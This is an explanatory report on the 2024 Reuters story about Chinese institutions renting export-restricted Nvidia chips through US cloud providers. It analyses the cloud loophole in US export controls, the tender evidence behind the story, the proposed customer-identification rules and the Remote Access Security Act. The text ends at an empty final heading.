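# The 2024 Reuters report on Chinese institutions renting restricted Nvidia chips through US clouds

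## Why could Chinese institutions legally rent chips they could not buy?

On August 23, 2024, Reuters reported that state-linked Chinese institutions were using Amazon's cloud service and its rivals to access advanced American AI chips that US export rules kept them from buying. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) drew on tender documents, the public notices in which an institution invites bids for a purchase or records who won the contract. The full text, which the US broadcaster Voice of America ran as *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*, refers to more than 50 such documents and at least 11 institutions, four of which named Amazon Web Services (AWS).

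Renting the chips did not break US law because American export controls govern the movement of goods, software and technical know-how, and a rented chip does not move. A buyer barred from receiving a chip can therefore still rent its computing power remotely, a gap known as the "cloud loophole." The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) specify which items need a license to leave the United States or to change hands abroad.

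### The chips and the limits on them

The A100 and H100 are Nvidia processors for data centers. Both do enormous numbers of multiplications at once, and multiplication is most of the work in training a large language model (adjusting its billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well) and in running it afterwards. Reuters gave OpenAI's ChatGPT as an example of what they power. The H100, released in 2022, is much faster than the A100. Nvidia projected that a cluster of H100s would train GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, up to four times as fast as a cluster of A100s. In December 2025, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented AI clusters still ran mainly on the H100's generation of chips, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress.

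In October 2022, BIS added limits to the EAR that covered both chips. It did so through an interim final rule, which takes effect without waiting for public comment and may change afterwards. The rule covered any chip that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* (Chiao, 2023) records that Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, modified versions that avoided the rule by exchanging data more slowly. A year later, BIS (2023) rewrote the rule, effective November 17, 2023, and dropped the test of communication speed. Tom's Hardware expected this change to end sales of both substitutes in China (*US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China*).

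What remained was mainly a test of total processing performance (TPP), which BIS defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, where one step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The 2 is there because the industry counts such a step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers going into the multiplication. Chips generally run faster on shorter numbers, so multiplying by the length stops a manufacturer from looking better or worse by its choice of format, and where the formats still disagree BIS takes the highest result.

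The strictest export controls apply to data-center chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 312 by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 4,992, which is 4 percent over the limit. The H100 has the same processing performance as its successor, the H200, according to IFP. The news comparison *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the H200 a TPP of 15,840, or 3.3 times the limit. (IFP's own figure of "almost 10x" fits a lower limit of 1,600, which BIS applies to chips with high performance for their area.) In 2024, BIS reviewed applications to ship chips of this class to China with a presumption of denial, though President Trump has since said that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 there.

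### What moves in a cloud rental

A cloud provider such as AWS buys the chips, installs them in servers in its own data center and charges customers for time on the servers. The industry calls this infrastructure as a service (IaaS), meaning the customer rents raw computing power rather than a finished application. The customer, who may be on another continent, opens an account, picks a type of server and uploads a program and data for the chips to process. The customer then downloads the results, such as a trained model or a batch of answers. When the rental ends, the provider can rent the same chips to someone else.

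BIS defines an export as an actual shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, a reexport as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a single foreign country. If the server is in Virginia, the chip has not left the United States. If it is in Singapore, the provider had to meet any license requirement that applied when it sent the chip there, but a customer in Shenzhen who logs in later does not move the chip across a border.

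The definition of an in-country transfer comes closest to covering chip rental. In ordinary speech, someone who rents a chip is using it, so one could argue that every new rental abroad changes the end user. BIS has not read the definition that way, and an exchange in its 2023 rule suggests why. A commenter argued that sending a machine to a repair shop should not count as a transfer. BIS disagreed because the person who receives the item puts it to a new use. A cloud customer never receives the item. The EAR do treat a change of control as an export for spacecraft, the one case where nothing has to move. That provision offered a model for a broader definition, but nobody had extended it to computers.

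### The advice BIS gave from 2009 onward

The EAR list activities that are not exports, but the list does not include renting out computing power. That exemption comes from letters in which BIS answered questions from industry. The first, dated January 13, 2009, covered cloud computing and "grid" computing, in which a customer runs programs on a loose group of scattered machines. BIS (2009) replied that selling computational capacity was a service outside the EAR, since the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user." The provider also had no duty to ask about its customer's nationality. Software or manuals that the provider sends along can still need a license, unless they are publicly available.

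According to BIS's letter, a foreign customer that downloads the output of a computation is the "principal party in interest" because it gets the main benefit, but it cannot be the exporter because it is not in the United States. The provider is not the exporter either. A rental to a foreign customer therefore seems to have no exporter under the letter's wording, although CSET's *Response to October 17 2023 AC/S IFR Request for Public Comment* (2024), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, summarizes BIS's position as making the customer the exporter.

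BIS could have decided otherwise, and the same letter contains a precedent for restricting remote use. One license exception for computers already made it a condition of export that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria not use the machines, either in person or over a network. But BIS decided that this condition did not apply to a cloud where a job may run on any of many machines and nobody can tell which, because applying it there would be impractical.

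BIS widened the exemption in later letters. In 2011, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), it told providers that they needed no licenses for foreign IT staff who had access to customers' controlled data. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) then applied the 2009 reasoning to finished software, concluding that a foreign user who sends data to a US server and gets processed data back, without downloading the program, has not caused an export of software. Latham & Watkins cautions that these opinions answered particular facts and that BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. That caution is fair, since the 2009 facts (customers storing data or running pre-determined programs) seem far from training a language model on H100s. Even so, Wise (2026), a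 trade lawyer, wrote in January 2026 that BIS still did not consider cloud services to be exports and that the industry had relied on this for nearly twenty years.

After the October 2022 controls, a commenter told BIS that Chinese users could send their computing jobs to machines in other countries, possibly including the United States, and asked how the rule was consistent with the letters of 2009 and 2011. BIS answered in the October 2023 rule that it was "also concerned" and was still considering a regulatory response, and it asked the public for suggestions. It did not withdraw the letters, and it includes both in its published list of advisory opinions.

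### What providers could not do even then

A separate part of the EAR restricts what "US persons" can do. The term covers US companies, citizens and permanent residents anywhere, and any person in the United States. The restrictions can apply to a service even when no controlled item moves. The current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”*, forbids US persons to support, without a license, work on nuclear explosives or missiles in specified countries, or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere. It also forbids unlicensed support for military-intelligence uses and users in China and several other countries, a rule BIS added in January 2021. Support includes any service that the US person knows may help with any of these. BIS counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a provider with that awareness cannot avoid the rule by choosing not to confirm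 it.

These exceptions were narrow. BIS defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of the armed services or national guard, which leaves out most of an army and nearly every university. BIS did not propose extending the limits on US persons to military end users in general until July 2024, weeks before the Reuters story, in *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024). The Entity List names foreign organizations that need a license, which BIS often refuses, but this requirement applies to exports, reexports and transfers. A listed organization could therefore rent computing power like anyone else, provided the service did not fall under one of the prohibitions on support.

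### The stricter rule for physical chips

BIS was meanwhile tightening its rules on hardware. Since November 17, 2023, an exporter has needed a license to send an advanced chip to any company headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), which includes China. The rule applies wherever the receiving company is located. A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore could not receive an H100 unless the exporter had a license, though a Chinese university could rent one from an American provider there.

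In January 2025 BIS folded the headquarters rule's license requirement for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license regime, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 it announced that it would not enforce that regime's new requirements, and exporters began to ask whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, 2026, that it still enforces the older requirement because it predates the Diffusion Rule. The guidance concerns chip exports to companies covered by the headquarters rule and places no new limit on renting.

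### Was the gap a failure?

In the 2023 rule, BIS explained that China sought advanced chips and supercomputing capacity to build AI models that would help it surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. If the controls were meant to prevent this, they needed to deny China computing power, which renting still provides. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that the loophole had concerned him for years and that Congress was "long overdue" to deal with it. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House committee on China, later argued for a bill on remote access, saying that American chips in data centers outside China were fueling the Chinese Communist Party's AI ambitions. The argument for restricting rentals is strongest for training, because a customer can keep a model trained on rented chips and continue using it after the account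 closes.

The case for allowing rental starts from the provider's ability to cut off the customer. The owner of an exported H100 can resell it, lend it to a military laboratory or run it until it wears out, whereas a renter has to keep paying an American company that can close the account the same day. CSET, which advised BIS in January 2024 against restricting rental, gave other reasons. It thought the headquarters rule had already dealt with the most worrying route, Chinese cloud companies stocking data centers abroad. It also expected Chinese bodies doing military or intelligence work to avoid foreign clouds, partly because of China's own data security law. And it doubted that a US restriction would deny China much, since foreign providers could take over the business. The Indian company Yotta, for example, had 16,000 H100s on order for delivery by July 2024, and exports to India needed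 no license. Chinese developers with nowhere to rent might turn to domestic chips and so help China's chip designers, while Washington would lose a source of information about Chinese AI. The Software & Information Industry Association also objected, warning in its *Response to BIS RFC on Export Controls* (2024) that overlapping regulations would undermine US leadership and the ability of American firms to trade globally.

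CSET's view that the problem was small was partly a guess. It inferred this partly because there was little public evidence that users in China were training leading models on foreign clouds, and it expected demand to grow as the chips available inside China fell further behind. The points about foreign competitors and domestic chips are stronger, because a US rule alone does not remove either.

The case for rental is weakest on oversight. A provider can close an account, or learn anything from it, only if it knows who is using the chips, and under the 2009 letter it had no duty to ask a customer's nationality. The person whose questions prompted that letter had also told BIS that a provider cannot see which application a customer is running. Reuters reported that the four institutions that named AWS in their tenders got cloud access through Chinese resellers, not directly from Amazon.

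## What did the tender documents show, and what did they leave unproven?

Baptista and colleagues found the resellers' names in tenders that Chinese universities and state institutes post on open databases. A companion Reuters list gives the details for each of the 11 institutions. Reuters said the documents came from the past year, but one request, from the car maker Changan, dates from May 2023.

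An invitation to bid shows only what an institution wanted, while an award notice shows which supplier it chose and often the price. Neither shows that anyone logged in to a server. The table starts with the cases that best support the story's main claim that Chinese institutions were getting access to restricted chips through American clouds.

| Institution | What it sought | Price (yuan) | Intermediary | Named US provider | Did the purchase go through? |
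|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen University | Account with access to A100 and H100 servers (March 2024) | 200,000 | Yunda Technology | AWS | Yes, and nobody disputes it |
| Fujian Chuanzheng Communications College | Account with access to clusters of over 4,000 A100s (August 2023) | 85,000 | Xiamen Hanwei Software Technology | AWS | Yes, but AWS denies that it involved restricted chips |
| Zhejiang Lab | Computing services for its language model (April 2024) | 184,000 (planned) | None named | AWS | The lab says no; Reuters could not tell |
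| Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) | Four months on a server with eight A100s (April 2024) | 196,000 | Shenzhen Yunbing Technology | None | Yes |
| University of Science and Technology of China (USTC), Suzhou institute | Rental of 500 servers with eight A100s each (March 2024) | Not reported | Hefei Advanced Computing Center Operation Management | None | Supplier on record in April 2024 |
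| Tsinghua University | Rental of 10 or more servers with eight A100s each (November 2023) | Almost 500,000 (planned) | Beijing Parallel Technology | None | Contract awarded |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | Three-year cloud account with A100 computing | Not reported | Inner Mongolia Tongfang Exploration Technology | None | Contract awarded |
| China Coal Research Institute | Four A100 servers (June 2024) | Not reported | None named | None | Unknown |
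| National Center of Technology Innovation for EDA | Overseas account for using Claude 3 (April 2024) | 600,000 | None named | AWS | Yes |
| Sichuan University | 40 million tokens for OpenAI models (April 2024) | Not reported | Sichuan Province Xuedong Technology | Microsoft Azure | Yes |
| Chongqing Changan Automobile | Accounts for OpenAI models (May 2023) | Not reported | None named | Microsoft Azure | Unknown |

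### The four institutions that named Amazon

The evidence is strongest for Shenzhen University. Its tender document lists both chips, the cloud, the price and the reseller, and records the money as spent. Neither the university nor the reseller, Yunda Technology, answered Reuters. AWS did not dispute the case and said only that it complies with all applicable US laws. Renting the chips was legal, so that statement would be true even if the university had used them.

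The university did not specify its project, and an AWS account gives access to many kinds of server, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money it spent on A100s and H100s. Any H100s it used were probably abroad. CloudOptimo's August 2024 price record, *EC2 Instance Type*, lists prices for Amazon's eight-H100 server in ten places, including Virginia, Tokyo and London, but none in mainland China.

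The Fujian college's document mentions 4,000 chips, but the college paid only 85,000 yuan, or about $11,900, which makes it implausible that it had that many to itself for any useful length of time. Amazon's list price for a server with eight A100s was $32.77 an hour in July 2024, according to CloudPrice's *p5.48xlarge*. At that rate, the sum would have rented 4,000 A100s for about 44 minutes. The number more likely refers to the size of the clusters that Amazon advertises. CloudOptimo's record similarly describes H100 servers as part of clusters of up to 20,000 chips.

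AWS told Reuters that most of the small contract paid for skills training and that the cloud portion "did not use any of the restricted AI chips." AWS has an interest in saying so, but it can also see what the account ran, and the college said one purpose was to train cloud-computing staff. Neither the college nor its supplier replied to Reuters.

Zhejiang Lab, a state-run research institute, wanted AWS computing power for its language model GeoGPT because it could not get enough from Alibaba. Reuters does not mention a specific chip in that tender. The lab said it had not gone through with the purchase but did not explain why. Reuters could not establish whether the purchase took place.

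The chip-design center helps Chinese companies prepare designs for mass production. EDA stands for electronic design automation, the software engineers use to lay out chips. The center spent 600,000 yuan (about $84,000), three times as much as Shenzhen University, and wanted access to Claude 3, a language model from the American company Anthropic. This differs from renting a chip, because a customer who sends questions to Claude only gets answers, and the provider decides what the chips run.

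Shenzhen University is the only one of the 11 institutions whose documents tie restricted chips to a named American cloud without anyone disputing it. Baptista and colleagues wrote that all four institutions accessed AWS through Chinese intermediaries, but the companion list names a reseller for only two of them and includes Zhejiang Lab's denial.

The two requests that named Microsoft's cloud, Azure, also concerned models. Sichuan University bought 40 million tokens (the word fragments providers use to measure and bill a model's use) for a generative AI platform it was building. Changan, which is state-owned, wanted a Microsoft-authorized retailer to set up accounts and build OpenAI's technology into its systems. Neither request was to rent GPUs, the type of processor that includes the A100 and H100.

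### Five A100 requests with no American provider

The other five institutions asked for A100s, and Reuters names no American company as the provider for any of them. The chips could have been in China already, because Nvidia could sell A100s there until the controls of October 2022, and the rule did not remove those already in the country. USTC had 25 servers with eight A100s each, according to *超算中心简介* (Shen, 2023), an introduction to the university's supercomputing center.

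Small Chinese clouds also rented out A100s. TrendForce's *China Bypasses Restrictions to Acquire NVIDIA Chips* (2024) relays a Financial Times report that four of them charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s. The same setup cost about $10 an hour in the United States, according to GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*, so a university looking for cheap A100 time had good reason to rent in China.

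Tsinghua's supplier fits this explanation. Stock analysts Zhu and Zhao (2023) write in *并行科技* that Beijing Parallel Technology runs a network that sends customers' jobs to other organizations' machines, including the national supercomputing centers in Guangzhou, Wuxi and Jinan. This makes machines in China a more likely source of Tsinghua's A100s than an American cloud, but it does not prove that the chips were in China. In a separate tender, *高性能 GPU算力服务公开招标公告* (2024), Tsinghua University sought 64 GPUs for 120 days to train and test large models that handle several kinds of data. It offered up to 2.8 million yuan, several times the budget of the tender Reuters found, and refused bids that offered imported services.

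The coal institute may have wanted to buy hardware rather than use a cloud service. Reuters groups it with institutions seeking chips "via cloud services," but says it wanted to purchase four servers.

The location of the chips matters because if they were in China, the question is how they got there, perhaps legally before October 2022 and perhaps by smuggling. If they were in Virginia or Singapore, the issue is remote access. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan 2026, Carnegie Endowment) obscures this distinction. It says at least eleven state-linked entities had sought restricted technology through clouds in third countries, but the Reuters list gives no server location for any of the 11.

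### How much computing the money bought

Shenzhen University's 200,000 yuan came to $27,996. CloudPrice records $98.32 an hour as the July 2024 price of an eight-H100 server in Amazon's US data centers, so the most H100 time that the money could buy at that price was

$27,996 ÷ $98.32 ≈ 285 server-hours, and 285 × 8 = 2,280 chip-hours.

That is one server running continuously for just under twelve days. If the university had spent everything on A100s instead, it would have had about 6,800 chip-hours. The reseller's margin would lower both figures, as would using a server in a more expensive region (Tokyo cost a quarter more). Amazon's later prices would give the wrong estimate, because AWS cut the hourly rate for H100 servers by 44 percent from June 2025 (*Announcing up to 45% price reduction for Amazon EC2 NVIDIA GPU-accelerated instances*, 2025).

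For comparison, Meta used 30.84 million H100-hours to train the largest version of its 2024 language model, Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* includes Meta's description of the model, which gives this figure. Shenzhen University would have had to repeat its purchase about 13,500 times to match it. Even the smallest version, with 8 billion parameters, took 640 times as much computing as the university could have bought.

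Even a small purchase can be useful. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, later told Bloomberg that one server with eight of Nvidia's newer H200 chips is enough to adapt a leading Chinese open-weight model (which anyone can download and modify) for military purposes. Twelve days on eight H100s looks closer to that kind of job than to training a large model from scratch, although Shenzhen University's purpose is unknown.

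SUSTech got much more for its money. Four months is about 122 days, so the rental covered

8 chips × 122 days × 24 hours = 23,424 A100-hours,

at 196,000 yuan, or 8.4 yuan ($1.17) per A100-hour. Amazon's list price was $4.10. The discounts that AWS offers for long commitments require one or three years, so a reseller supplying Amazon's servers for four months at SUSTech's price would probably have lost money on every hour. The server was probably not Amazon's. The price does not settle which country it was in, since SUSTech paid about $9.40 per server-hour, somewhat less than the $10 that the Financial Times found in the United States and well above the $6 in China.

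The USTC institute asked for 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips, twenty times as many as Shen counted on the university's own machines. Running together, the chips would have used up SUSTech's four months of computing in under six hours. At SUSTech's rate, they would have cost about $112,000 a day.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on H100s, each of which has about 3.2 times the total processing performance of an A100. By this rough conversion, if the A100s worked as efficiently as Meta's chips did, 4,000 of them could train the smallest Llama 3.1 in about seven weeks, the 70-billion-parameter version in under eight months, and the largest in nearly three years. The institute did not give a purpose, and it may have wanted to divide the servers among many smaller projects.

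The USTC institute's request is the only one on the list big enough for serious model training. The April 2024 procurement document lists the Hefei company as supplier but doesn't name the cloud provider, which Reuters could not identify. In May 2024, after the institute had its supplier, the Commerce Department added USTC to the Entity List for acquiring American quantum-computing technology that could help China's military and for involvement in China's nuclear program. SUSTech's Department of Mechanical and Energy Engineering has been on the US Unverified List since February 2022, which obliges trading partners to take extra compliance steps. But SUSTech's A100 rental was for computer science.

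### How the companies responded

Amazon's reply about US law did not settle whether it had been seeking Chinese customers for products they were not supposed to use. In May 2024 Chu Ruisong, president of AWS Greater China, told a conference in Shanghai that Bedrock, Amazon's platform for using other companies' models, offered Claude 3. Amazon's Chinese-language posts promoted "world-class AI models" and named the Chinese gaming firm Source Technology as a client using Claude. Two former executives told Reuters that Amazon had sales teams for Chinese clients in China and abroad.

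After Reuters asked for comment, Amazon added a notice to dozens of posts warning readers that its cloud regions in China did not offer every service. It took down several other promotions, among them the Source Technology post, and did not explain why. These changes suggest Amazon saw the posts as a problem, but they are not evidence that any particular customer broke a rule.

AWS and Anthropic both pointed to Anthropic's terms, which prohibited access to Claude from within China. But at the time, Anthropic let a Chinese company's subsidiary use Claude if the subsidiary was in a supported country. Amazon's Chinese clients could therefore have been using Claude legitimately, depending on where they were. That exception is harder to apply to the chip-design center, because it helps companies in China and had bought an overseas account specifically to reach Claude.

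OpenAI said that it did not support its own services in China and that Microsoft's policies governed Azure's version of them. Microsoft did not respond, so nobody explained whether those policies allowed the sale to Sichuan University. Nvidia did not comment on any of the deals.

### What tenders miss, and what later reviews found

The count of 11 public institutions does not show the size of the whole market, because private companies do not have to advertise their cloud contracts in public tenders and are more likely to buy large amounts of computing. Osawa and Holmes reported in *Google, Microsoft Help Chinese Firms Skirt Ban on Nvidia Chips* (The Information) that Google and Microsoft were offering Chinese companies, including AI startups, Nvidia servers in data centers outside China. Smaller cloud providers around the world were also open to Chinese customers.

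Restricted chips can also be hard to spot in the tenders that cover them. In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* (2026), Costello analyzed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records for the data company WireScreen. He found that sellers often disguised American processors inside "domestic" Chinese servers, and that military buyers increasingly relied on intermediaries and firms that rent out computing. In *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), the Washington research group C4ADS found restricted chips among the many products in large orders. Searching notice titles for "A100" would miss purchases like these.

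Later evidence about renting is consistent with the 2024 story but strengthens it only a little. Reuters' *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia’s powerful H200 AI chips* (December 2025) drew on more than 100 tenders and academic papers and reported that Chinese institutions increasingly rented time on banned chips. Its example was Beihang University, a US-sanctioned school with a history of defense research, which was seeking a supplier of H200-level computing. Bloomberg later found seven universities with military ties seeking H200s. Two of them, Beihang and Northwestern Polytechnical University, wanted to rent, but they were still looking for suppliers, so their requests do not show whose chips they would have used. Bloomberg could not tell whether any of the seven had succeeded, and it found no sign of export violations or of requests for large numbers of chips.

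The later reviews correct one part of the 2024 account. Baptista and colleagues wrote that the institutions were using clouds to reach technology "that they cannot acquire otherwise," but some Chinese institutions evidently could get the chips themselves. Reuters' companion list names Tsinghua as one of the most frequent state-affiliated buyers of banned Nvidia chips, and WireScreen found that Tsinghua awarded contracts for A100s and H100s between November 2025 and May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* relays a Reuters finding that four universities bought servers containing restricted chips, including the Harbin Institute of Technology, which got eight A100s in July 2025. Closing off cloud rentals would not have left buyers like these without Nvidia hardware.

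The known hardware purchases are small as well. In a September report, C4ADS (2026) counted at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes bought between July 2025 and January 2026. It considers these figures almost certainly too low because it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the available documents. An Nvidia spokesperson told Bloomberg that it would be "silly" to think China's military would rely on a few dozen second-hand GPUs. This is a fair point about the chips in the tenders, but not about whatever the tenders leave out.

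The evidence is thinnest for the arrangement the Reuters headline suggests, in which a Chinese customer logs in to a data center in the United States. Tan thinks this probably happens but finds much less information about it than about rentals in Southeast Asia. He suspects that Chinese companies avoid US data centers in favor of third countries because Washington can collect intelligence more easily within the United States.

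## What customer checks and laws were proposed?

Almost seven months before the Reuters story, BIS proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. It published the proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), on January 29, 2024, and took comments until April 29. BIS was mainly worried about hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move to new ones before investigators catch up.

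Two executive orders led to the proposal. Executive Order 13984, which President Trump signed on January 19, 2021, required the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer (KYC) checks by providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) and a way to cut off foreign hackers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, added checks by foreign resellers and reports on the training of large AI models. Because both orders relied on the president's emergency economic powers rather than export control law, BIS could regulate cloud accounts without first deciding that a rental was an export.

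### The January 2024 proposal

Each American provider would have had to run a program to identify its customers. It would collect every customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to reach the account. It would then verify the identities of foreign customers, with documents or by other means, until it reasonably believed it knew who they were. For an organization, it would also have to identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controlled the organization or owned at least 25 percent of it. The provider would keep these records for two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

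American resellers would have had the same duties. BIS could not supervise a reseller in China as easily, so its proposal would have let American providers do business only with foreign resellers that ran an equivalent program. A provider that received evidence that a reseller was not doing so would have had 30 days to end the relationship.

A provider would also have had to report to Commerce when it knew that a foreign customer could use its service to train a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity, such as finding software vulnerabilities. The report would identify the customer and disclose the training run. BIS left the technical threshold for later, but Biden's order had set a provisional one of more than 10²⁶ operations. Shenzhen University's budget would have bought at most 2,280 hours on an H100, which can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second.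 Even at full speed, that gives

990 × 10¹² × 3,600 × 2,280 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ operations,

or about one 12,000th of the threshold. The 4,000 A100s that the USTC institute in Suzhou sought would have needed two and a half years at full speed to reach it. The training report was a tool for watching the very largest projects, and it would probably have missed every purchase on the Reuters list.

Commerce would also have gained the power to ban a particular foreign customer, or customers from a whole foreign jurisdiction, or to set conditions on their accounts. It would have needed reasonable grounds to connect them with malicious cyber activity. The Secretary of Commerce would first have had to investigate, consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A ban would have taken effect 30 days after publication. Renting chips that a customer could not import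 would not have been a ground for a ban, so this power was unlikely to affect a university training an ordinary language model.

### What the industry objected to

In 2021, BIS received 21 comments on an early outline of the rule, which dealt with the identity checks and the bans and predate the AI provisions. Most commenters worried about cost. BIS accepted that some providers would face new expenses, but it let each one design a program to suit its size and risks, and it dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers. Providers with good security practices could also apply for an exemption, which some commenters opposed because they thought exemptions would defeat the rule's purpose.

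Others thought bans would drive foreign customers to foreign clouds. BIS responded by making competitive harm one of the factors the Secretary had to consider. This might have prevented a careless ban, but customers would still have had a reason to switch, since a foreign company selling its own computing power would have none of these duties.

Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to get around identity verification. BIS did not rebut this directly, but it proposed that providers update their programs every year to keep up with new threats and tell Commerce how often they had failed to verify a foreign customer.

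BIS agreed with commenters who objected to covering foreign subsidiaries, so an American provider's subsidiary abroad would not itself count as a US provider. This matters for Chinese customers using servers in Singapore or Tokyo, because some may have contracts with a local subsidiary instead of the American parent.

### Could the checks have seen past a reseller?

On paper, the proposed customer checks could have covered Shenzhen University's AWS account, which Yunda Technology supplied. A foreign company that opens an account to resell the service fits BIS's definition of a foreign reseller. Amazon would have had to ensure that Yunda ran an identification program, and Yunda would have had to verify the university.

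However, the university's name would have stayed in Yunda's records. Commerce could have required Amazon to provide a copy of the reseller's program within ten days, but the program describes procedures and doesn't list customers. The US government would have routinely received names only through the training reports, and the purchase was far too small to require one. To learn more, investigators would have needed records held by a company in China.

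The checks also relied on resellers to disclose that they were resellers. If Yunda had opened an ordinary account, Amazon would have verified Yunda and anyone who owned at least a quarter of it. The university was Yunda's client, not its owner, so the ownership check would not have revealed it. Amazon might have noticed logins from a university network, but a customer can disguise those. Even if Amazon had identified the university, the proposal would not have required it to refuse the sale.

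The proposal now appears to be dormant. On January 20, 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers, the two parts most relevant to the tenders. The 2021 order, with its basic identity checks, stayed in effect. In 2026, Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, drafted a House bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies*, that would order Commerce to require the same kind of verification. The bill would have been largely redundant if Commerce had finished its own rule.

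### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress considered a different approach, bringing remote use under export control law. Reuters mentioned a House bill from April 2024 that would do this, the first *Remote Access Security Act* (2024). The House passed it on September 9, 2024, seventeen days after the story appeared, but it stalled in the Senate. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025 as H.R. 2683. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 51 to 0 that month, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

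The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House's *Remote Access Security Act* adds remote access as a fourth activity and applies the law's provisions on licenses, penalties and enforcement to it. The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce has determined that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. US jurisdiction covers American-made items anywhere in the world, so an H100 would qualify whether it was in Singapore or Virginia.

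The bill by itself would not ban any rentals. As Latham & Watkins point out, BIS would have to write regulations specifying the items, the license requirements and the policy for reviewing applications. The agency would have to keep two congressional committees informed but would not need their approval.

In December 2025, Senators Dave McCormick, Ron Wyden, Tom Cotton and Chris Coons introduced a narrower, bipartisan version, the *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), or S. 3519.

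| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US jurisdiction | Only items on the Commerce Control List, where BIS lists specific controlled goods, software and technology |
| Users | Any foreign person | Governments, organizations and people tied to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including companies with a parent there |
| Services | Any network connection | IaaS only |
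| Risk | Use "could pose" a serious risk | Use "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Senate bill also gives examples of dangerous uses, including training models that make weapons of mass destruction easier to build, offensive cyber operations, and surveillance that undermines human rights. The difference in the risk test could matter a great deal for purchases like those in the tenders. Most of the institutions gave little or no detail about how they would use the chips, and it is easier to argue that an unknown use could be dangerous than that it has proved dangerous.

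Both versions would let BIS require a license for Shenzhen University's rental, if the Secretary made the necessary finding. In theory, they would also cover a Chinese university that rents American-made A100s from a Chinese data center. But a Chinese cloud company is unlikely to apply to Washington for permission, so the power would have little effect on the five A100 requests for which Reuters named no American provider.

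### Which cloud services should the law cover?

In its paper *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, supports the legislation but considers the Senate's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow. A developer can train a model on rented servers or on a managed platform, where the provider runs the servers and the customer supplies the data and settings. The US standards agency, NIST, classes managed platforms of this kind as "platform as a service", which the Senate bill leaves out. A Chinese developer who needed a license to rent servers could therefore do the same training on a managed platform without one. IAPS recommends adding platforms to the definition, along with any comparable service for developing or running AI models.

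This criticism seems right, because the security risk comes from the computing power and does not depend on who configures the server. But finished software is also a cloud service, and IAPS warns that a very broad law would give the executive branch sweeping authority over ordinary software. The House bill appears to be that broad. It could give BIS clear power over access to American AI models, including access by the three institutions on the Reuters list that wanted Claude or OpenAI's models. The Senate bill would probably not cover those three.

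The Secretary of Commerce has already sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license to export or transfer its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. The letter relied on existing rules about military-intelligence users, and IAPS found it unclear whether the letter covered people who only used the models online. Anthropic shut off access to the models anyway. IAPS argues that Congress should settle the question in the new law, so that officials do not have to stretch rules written for other purposes.

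### Who supported the bill, and where it stands

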